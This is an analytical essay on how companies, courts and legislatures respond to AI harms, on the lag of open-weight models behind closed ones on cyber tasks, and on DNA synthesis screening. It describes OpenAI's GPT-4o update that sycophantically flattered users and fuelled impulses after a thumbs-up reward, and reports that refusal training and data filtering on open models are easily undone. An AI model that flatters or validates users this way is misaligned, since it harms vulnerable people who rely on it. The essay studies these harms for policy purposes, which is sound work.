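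A fall from 90% to 40% in the share of errors caught is large but possible. With the costs in Lijo's example, a worker who knew the true error rates would go from catching about 92% of errors to about 58%, and uncaught errors would stay at 0.85% of drafts. If the worker believed that the new model erred in 1.4% of drafts when the true rate was 2%, they would catch 40% of its errors.

Uncaught errors fall if checking becomes easy enough that people keep doing it. A link to the exact passage makes checking easier than a confident explanation does, and an automatic citation check works even when the user is tired. It also helps if the model flags answers it may not know, so that users can see which ones to check. Penalties help if they fall on the person who could have caught the error. Once the model's error rate drops below the old rate of uncaught errors, 1.0% in this example, people could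 stop checking altogether and still let through fewer errors than before.

That last route is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone being careful. But the total number of uncaught errors would still rise if use grew faster than the error rate fell.

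## How quickly do companies, courts and legislatures respond to a known harm?

Some faults show up only once people use a model, so the optimistic case depends on how quickly someone responds. Two harms have been publicized enough to measure the delay: chatbots that made a user's mental health crisis worse, and AI-made sexual images of real people. Companies mostly responded within days or months, while legislatures mostly took years. The main lawsuits against OpenAI were still undecided in December 2026. Many of the quick responses were only partial fixes, and there is hardly any evidence on whether users were harmed less.

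### Four days in April

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release was complete on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

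The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement). The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update. Afterwards it promised to add such tests and to block launches over problems it couldn't quantify.

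OpenAI took four days to withdraw the update, which is about as fast as this kind of response gets. It had the old version ready, users were posting absurd examples, and nobody had to agree on a legal standard first. But the withdrawal fixed only the problem that the update had introduced. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents' lawsuit Carlini describes, died on April 11, two weeks before the update, when OpenAI was presumably still running the version it later restored.

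### From a lawsuit to better replies

Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. On October 27 it released *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave figures on users in crisis and measurements of an improved model.

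That is a delay of two months from the Raine lawsuit, but similar cases were public before then. The Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in March 2023 that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another company's app, and in October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's death. The delay from the Belgian report was more than two and a half years.

OpenAI's estimates cover three groups of users. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the company's figure for that month.

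| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and the share of messages in the first row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such low percentages a lot. For example, if its detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%. The detector also misses some people who are in danger.

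These figures show how many people a bad reply could hurt. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.05% is 9 million messages. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in bad replies, graded by clinicians | Good replies in an automated test |
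|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | from 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | from 50% to 97% |

Some of the differences between columns may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. The automated test probably exaggerates the gain, because OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, and almost any other model would score better on those cases.

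The clinicians' grades are more convincing, although two experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures for real use are the most relevant, but OpenAI gave the size of the fall without the rate before or after it. A 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 9 million messages a week, about 315,000 bad replies would remain each week in the first case and about 32,000 in the second.

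Even so, this is one of the better cases for the optimists. Use would have to nearly triple to offset a 65% fall in the rate of bad replies (1 ÷ 0.35 is about 2.9), and ChatGPT's weekly users grew by far less than that in the following year. If OpenAI measured the improvement accurately, the improvement lasted, and the share of users in crisis and their use per person stayed the same, then the total number of bad replies fell, and the total harm from them may have fallen too.

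### Parental controls and age checks

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine lawsuit. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their activity so it could automatically give children a more restricted version. ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17, followed on August 18, almost a year after the lawsuit.

Outsiders tested what the last of these changed. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a group within the charity Common Sense Media, ran a full set of tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts in all.

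ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to refer the user to crisis services in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations that warranted it. When testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. A parent who has switched alerts on would probably expect one when a child explicitly mentions suicide, though OpenAI may have wanted to avoid frightening parents over a single ambiguous message.

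The age check failed too. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Some protections got worse after the launch. The institute takes some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, and it says it has full editorial independence. Its prompts don't show how often real teenagers run into these failures, but comparing results from before and after the launch is useful because so little else changed.

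Controls for teenagers also don't cover most of the people in the early lawsuits. Five of the first cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Better replies from ChatGPT could have helped all five, including the three adults whom parental alerts could not have helped.

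State legislatures acted at about the same time. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a human-like relationship with the user, to look out for suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. California passed a similar law in October 2025 that adds break reminders for children and lets people sue over violations. It took effect in January 2026, about 14 months after the Florida mother's lawsuit, which is quick for a legislature. Under both laws, it is unclear whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion.

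### What happened to the users?

OpenAI's figures and the Youth AI Safety Institute's both describe replies, and none of these measurements track what happens to people after the conversation ends. Clinicians can judge whether a reply is appropriate, but a user might ignore a good reply or get help despite a bad one.

National statistics are too coarse to show whether chatbots are contributing to fewer suicides. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots contributed to 100 of those deaths, preventing every one would lower the total by 0.2%, well within normal year-to-year variation. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make, but a rise in referrals could mean better detection or more people in crisis.

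OpenAI could produce better evidence. It gave teenagers the new version gradually, so some accounts had the protections weeks before others. If it chose the order more or less at random, it could compare how often signs of crisis reappeared in the earlier and later accounts. This would be closer to measuring harm than grading replies is, although signs of crisis are not the same as harm.

Individual cases show at least that the problem continued after the fixes. A 15-year-old in Lebanon told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026 and died that April, according to his family's lawsuit. OpenAI had already introduced the improved replies, parental controls and age estimates. The family alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's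 Suicide* (2026). One death can't show whether such cases have become rarer.

### Thirty-three lawsuits and nine states

Families filed lawsuits much faster than the courts could resolve them. Fortune (2025) reported that seven more plaintiffs, six of them adults, sued in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases.

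A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but someone who sues over a service generally has to prove carelessness. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as encouraging emotional intimacy, are product defects, while OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Fifteen months after the Raine lawsuit was filed, the families still did not know which standard they would have to meet.

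Courts can act quickly on a narrow request. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ordered it to keep the account blocked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* quotes her lawyer as saying the order took less than one business day. The judge only had to decide about one account, and blocking it temporarily would do little damage if the fear proved unfounded.

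In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general, who can sue on behalf of the public, wrote to twelve AI companies to warn them about harm to children (Louisiana Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*). Kentucky sued Character.AI the following January. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Florida sued nine months after the warning, and the other eight states sued almost 14 months after it.

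The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. Focusing on OpenAI's claims may make the cases easier to win, because it is simpler to show that a company misled its customers than that a chatbot caused a particular death. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

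OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It wants rules for the whole industry instead of for one company. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures are relevant to benefit but provide little evidence about risk, because the average could include a small group of teenagers who talk to it for hours.

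The lawsuits may also concern a product that has since changed. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations might date from before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. By the time a court decides, the model at issue will probably be several generations old. The closest precedent, the states' litigation against Meta, began in 2023 and ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement and new protections for children. At the same pace, the cases against OpenAI would end in 2029.

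Lawsuits can influence a company long before a verdict, however. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. It may have planned some of these protections anyway, but the timing suggests that publicity and the prospect of paying damages influenced the company more than any court order had by then. OpenAI had a further reason to take the states seriously in June 2026, when several of them subpoenaed it as it prepared to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026).

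### Sexual images of real people

The United States took much longer to pass a national law on fake sexual images. In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. At the time, making such a video took some skill and many pictures of the victim. Within a few years an app could produce a fake nude from a single photo, and teenagers began using these apps on their classmates.

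President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, more than seven years after the first deepfakes. The law came about partly because of an October 2023 case in which a Texas girl's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nude images of her. It makes it a federal crime to publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but gave them a further year to prepare.

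Prosecutors have begun to use the law. Atherton lists two cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, one against a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of fake pornography and the other against a Texas man. Both are accused of publishing the images, since the Act doesn't make it a crime just to create them.

Grok's images showed how much harm can occur before such a law has any effect. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Requests to remove individual images cannot keep up with that rate, even if the platform meets every 48-hour deadline. X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on January 9, 2026,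 and on January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

This took about three weeks, and the problem continued afterward. Atherton's list includes a January 30 incident in which Grok reportedly produced images after X users asked it to restore hidden parts of photos of children and women from the Jeffrey Epstein files. Another entry, dated April, concerns a Pennsylvania man who allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

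The European Union banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), about 11 months after the Grok images spread. Banning the tools can prevent images from being made, but it works only against sellers whom European authorities can find and punish.

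The best-known figures suggest that such images became more common, at least up to the end of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of it in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Some of that increase may reflect more searching, but a rise that large is hard to attribute to searching alone. Not every video shows a real child. The figures also predate the EU ban and the 48-hour rule, so they aren't evidence of whether either one works.

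Incident records are less useful here because they can't measure frequency. Twelve of the 148 entries in Atherton's list concern sexual images, and at least three of those incidents took place in schools, in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania, in early 2026. The two American cases came after publishing such images became a federal crime, which suggests that the law doesn't deter every teenager, and many have probably never heard of it.

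### Does the law lag behind technology?

Legal scholars call this kind of delay the pacing problem, a term Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. A legislature has to notice a harm, agree on its cause, draft a law and give companies time to comply, and by then the technology may have changed. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that acting earlier is also difficult, because a technology's harms are hardest to foresee when it is new and easiest to control. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is expensive.

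The EU's AI Act shows how technology can change while a law is being negotiated, and how the law's duties can be delayed after it passes. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed these to December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

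The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards tell companies how to comply, including how to test a system for errors. Some member states had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission wanted to reduce costs for businesses too, and dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July.

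So the postponement only partly supports the pacing argument. The EU had a finished law in 2024, before most companies had begun to use AI agents. The work of turning general duties into detailed instructions then delayed it, as did pressure from industry. Drafting the law faster would not have solved these problems or the lack of enforcement staff, which is also a familiar obstacle to the investment in resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

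The counter-argument is that much of the law doesn't need to catch up. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, argued against creating a special body of law for the internet. The ordinary law of sales and injuries covers people who sell lame horses or get kicked by horses, and Easterbrook thought ordinary law could handle most online disputes too. The same reasoning applies to AI. A fraudulent call is still fraud if the caller uses a cloned voice, and courts used rules older than ChatGPT to fine lawyers for invented citations.

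The cases against OpenAI support this argument well. The eight states are suing under existing consumer protection laws, and the families under negligence and product liability law, so neither had to wait for new legislation. But applying an existing law in practice can take years, as the dispute over products and services shows, and a lawsuit normally comes after someone has been hurt.

Suing under general law also requires a defendant. The families knew which company to sue, but the victim of a fake nude often doesn't know who made it. If a classmate did, he may have no money to pay damages. American law has long protected platforms from most liability for what their users post, so until the Take It Down Act a victim had little legal recourse against the site that displayed the image. A special law is therefore much more useful for images than for chatbots.

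### Which harms get a fast response?

The delays vary with whether the public can see a harm's victims, whether one company can stop the harm, and whether a simple rule or fix is available.

| Response | Visible victims | One company in control | Simple rule or fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Mostly annoyed users | Yes | Yes | 4 days from full release |
| X restricts Grok's image editing | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3 weeks |
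| OpenAI adds parental controls | Yes | Yes | Partly | About a month from the Raine lawsuit |
| EU bans nudification apps | Yes | No | Yes | About 11 months from the Grok images |
| US passes the Take It Down Act | Yes | No | Yes | 19 months from the Texas case, over 7 years from the first deepfakes |
| EU applies its high-risk duties | Few | No | No | Over 6½ years from the proposal |

Six well-known cases can't establish a rule. The control column is also misleading by itself because it mostly separates companies from legislatures, and a company can change its own product without a vote.

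Comparing responses by the same body is fairer. The EU used a single amendment to ban nudification apps and to postpone the high-risk duties by a year or more. Negotiations on the amendment had already begun when the Grok images spread, so legislators had a bill ready to carry the ban, which went through in under a year. The ban also needs little further explanation, whereas a high-risk duty such as managing the risks of hiring software needs standards, auditors and a definition of acceptable error.

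OpenAI's response times differ in a similar way. It withdrew a flattering model in four days because it had another to replace it with. It took two months to improve replies to people in crisis because no earlier version responded well to them. After a year, it still hadn't built a reliable alert for parents.

Legislatures seem to respond most to visible victims. A grieving parent or a humiliated schoolgirl gives politicians of both parties a reason to act, and few want to defend the other side. Someone who slowly withdraws from friends because a chatbot is easier company has no court case and perhaps no idea that anything is wrong. OpenAI estimates that as many users have conversations that suggest heightened attachment as have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the pattern in these cases holds, laws against the harm from such attachment will come much later, even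 if it turns out to affect more people.

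## How long before a dangerous ability is available without safeguards?

Legislatures have mostly acted on AI harms after seeing the victims. That would be too late for an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, so defences against those have to be ready before many people are able to cause them. The time available to prepare depends largely on how long a dangerous ability is available only in closed models, whose developers can block requests and ban users.

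Recent measurements suggest that open-weight models catch up in about four to eight months. Defences can take much longer to put in place. The US government made screening DNA orders a condition of research funding in April 2024, and a stricter version of the rule won't take full effect until October 2027.

### Why limits on access wear off

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that strict limits on access can hold for more than a couple of years, because the cost of building AI with a given ability falls over time. She still accepts much of the case for such limits. AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, some people would try, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.

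Each new leading model tends to cost more to train than the last. But once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner adds that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a gaming chip a couple of years later.

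Governments can therefore manage to keep track of the most advanced models, since only a few companies can afford to train them. Preventing misuse is harder because the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. A model that could help a novice make smallpox would stay just as dangerous after better models appeared, and every year more people could afford to build or run one like it. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

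Toner concludes that limits on access only provide time to adapt, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models closed for longer or by spotting an ability sooner, for example by measuring in trials how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. She thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

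### Nonproliferation or resilience?

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They want states to treat powerful AI much as they treat the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, and they propose three ways to keep it from terrorists:

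- Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop people from smuggling them.
- States would make sure that nobody could steal the weights of the most advanced models.
- AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens.

Toner is open to all of these as part of a broader strategy. She objects to making indefinite nonproliferation the goal, because chip controls can't stop someone who needs only eight chips in a basement. Protecting one company's weights also doesn't stop another company from publishing a similar model. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy looks better when nobody knows how to defend against an attack, because even a short delay is then valuable. But the delay would still end, because costs would keep falling.

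Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan for when an ability has already spread, by asking where society can still interrupt the chain from use to damage. Their own example is a phishing attack on a company that holds secrets. The last column of the table applies the same scheme to an engineered disease, using measures that Toner suggests.

| Aim | Targeted phishing | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
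| Avoid the harmful use | Keep staff names and contact details private | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend against the first harm | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Give protective equipment to people likely to meet the disease |
| Remedy the damage that follows | Plant false documents among the real ones | Detect the outbreak early and produce vaccines and treatments |

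These measures have the advantage of not restricting legitimate users. Stockpiling masks doesn't stop students from getting answers about virology, as a filter on such questions would. The disadvantage is that many organisations have to act, and the scheme can't be used to predict whether they will finish in time.

Toner has doubts about that herself. Someone might discover a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Power companies and hospitals might find it extremely hard to change their security practices. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she says she wouldn't like society's chances.

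She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to technologies that give criminals better tools, but no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves. A buffer between closed and open-weight models does little to help if the closed model causes the harm, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal.

### The lag in cybersecurity

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

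The models attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and attacking websites. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required ten years' experience. AISI also had each model make ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
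|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is therefore for GLM-5.2, the better of the two. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shortened, but with so few models, a difference of two or three months could partly reflect when companies happened to release them.

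The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices. Counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about a 45th of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. This fits Toner's account of falling costs, although these are prices for using a model, not for training one.

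AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them. But its simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence about the lag than the short tasks, partly because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that it can't predict from this result whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

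The lag differs slightly from the adaptation buffer because AISI counts from one release to another. Defenders would have more time if a developer warned them before releasing a model, and less if someone stole the weights.

### Kimi K3, and fields other than hacking

A stronger open-weight model arrived almost immediately. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already tested the model together.

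*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

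UK AISI and CAISI don't convert the gap into months, but their results are compatible with the earlier figure of 4 to 7 months. At that lag, open-weight models would match April's closed models between August and November, after Kimi K3's release in July.

The lag also depends on how success is measured. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it was only the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. Kimi K3 was probably only about three months behind in completing an attack at least once. It was further behind on reliability, since the two best closed models completed "The Last Ones" in six and seven runs out of ten. For an attacker who can keep trying, the first success may matter more than reliability.

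There is less evidence about other fields. In December 2025 AISI put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using outside data. Neither that figure nor the one for hacking measures biology directly. Specialised biological models, such as those that predict how a mutation will change a protein, often have no lag because their developers typically publish the weights.

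### Why safeguards on open-weight models don't last

AISI points out that developers permanently lose control over copies of a model once people have downloaded them. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can't update those copies or take them back.

Refusal training comes with the weights but is easy to remove, and the safeguards on the two models in AISI's July study barely hindered the tests. Developers of open-weight models therefore have a strong reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

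Developers can filter harmful information out of the training data. Anthropic tried this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The team used a program to identify harmful texts and trained new models without them. This cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by a third, while preserving their useful abilities. The reduction is worthwhile but leaves most of the harmful ability in place.

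*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data resists tampering far better than safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use such information if someone provided it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects most against people who couldn't have found the information themselves.

An October 2026 study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere tested how well filtering works in biology (Maiwald, McNeill et al., *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The researchers trained protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in words. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on all the available data, and others on data with the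 virus proteins removed.

Filtering hurt the larger models most, but only on viral proteins, as the researchers intended. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations much better at the largest size than at the smallest. Filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. The loss varied a lot between virus families. Much of it came from retroviruses, while some other families barely changed.

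Further training on the missing proteins undid the protection, restoring the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

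Those figures leave out the cost of finding the data, though most protein data is public. The models also learned little about a virus family unless their training data included proteins from that family. Restricting access to data that scientists haven't yet published might therefore protect more than filtering does. Maiwald and colleagues measured performance on viral proteins in general, and caution that nobody can reliably convert such scores into a risk of harm.

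### The slow arrival of DNA screening

Someone could use synthetic DNA to make a pathogen. Companies make this DNA to order, and benchtop machines can now print it in a laboratory. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer's instructions came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

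Dangerous abilities were available without adequate safeguards before chatbots existed. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the order adequately, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. An industry consortium promoted screening, but screening remained largely voluntary for decades.

In April 2024 the White House published a framework that tied federal research funding to buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, from April 2025, and sequences of at least 50 from October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months.

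They issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through software that the US standards agency, NIST, has checked. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

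Privately funded buyers don't have to comply with the new US rules on synthetic DNA, and they carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. The rules also don't cover benchtop DNA synthesis machines that laboratories already own. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that people could misuse those machines. Drew Endy of Stanford, also cited there, doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part on time.

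Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

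Rules vary in other countries. Britain issued screening guidance for all its suppliers and users of synthetic nucleic acids in October 2024, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. An international technical standard dates from 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it.

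| Measure | Proposed or published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First US funding condition | April 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 |
| Stricter US funding condition | Ordered May 2025, published November 2026 | Full force in October 2027 |
| US law for all suppliers | Bills in both houses | Not passed |
| British guidance | October 2024 | Published, as guidance |
| EU law | Commission proposal | Still a proposal in January 2026 |
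| International standard | 2024 | Published, but not binding |

About 41 months separate the first American framework from full enforcement of its replacement, five to ten times as long as a lag of four to eight months. If open-weight models caught up in biology at the general rate, the buffer that Toner described in 2025 had run out by early 2026, before the new policy existed.

The United States had some protection in the meantime, since some suppliers screen orders voluntarily and making a pathogen still takes practical skill. Much of the delay also had little to do with how hard screening is. Under the 2024 timetable, the 50-nucleotide standard would have taken effect a year earlier than it now will.

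Screening software has kept up better than the rules have. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, examined four tools recently updated to catch dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. Horvitz still thinks screening urgently needs new methods as AI design advances.

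Even supporters of screening expect gaps for years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because up to a fifth might still not do so, they also want to make it hard for criminals to work out which suppliers those are.

### Disease monitoring and stockpiles

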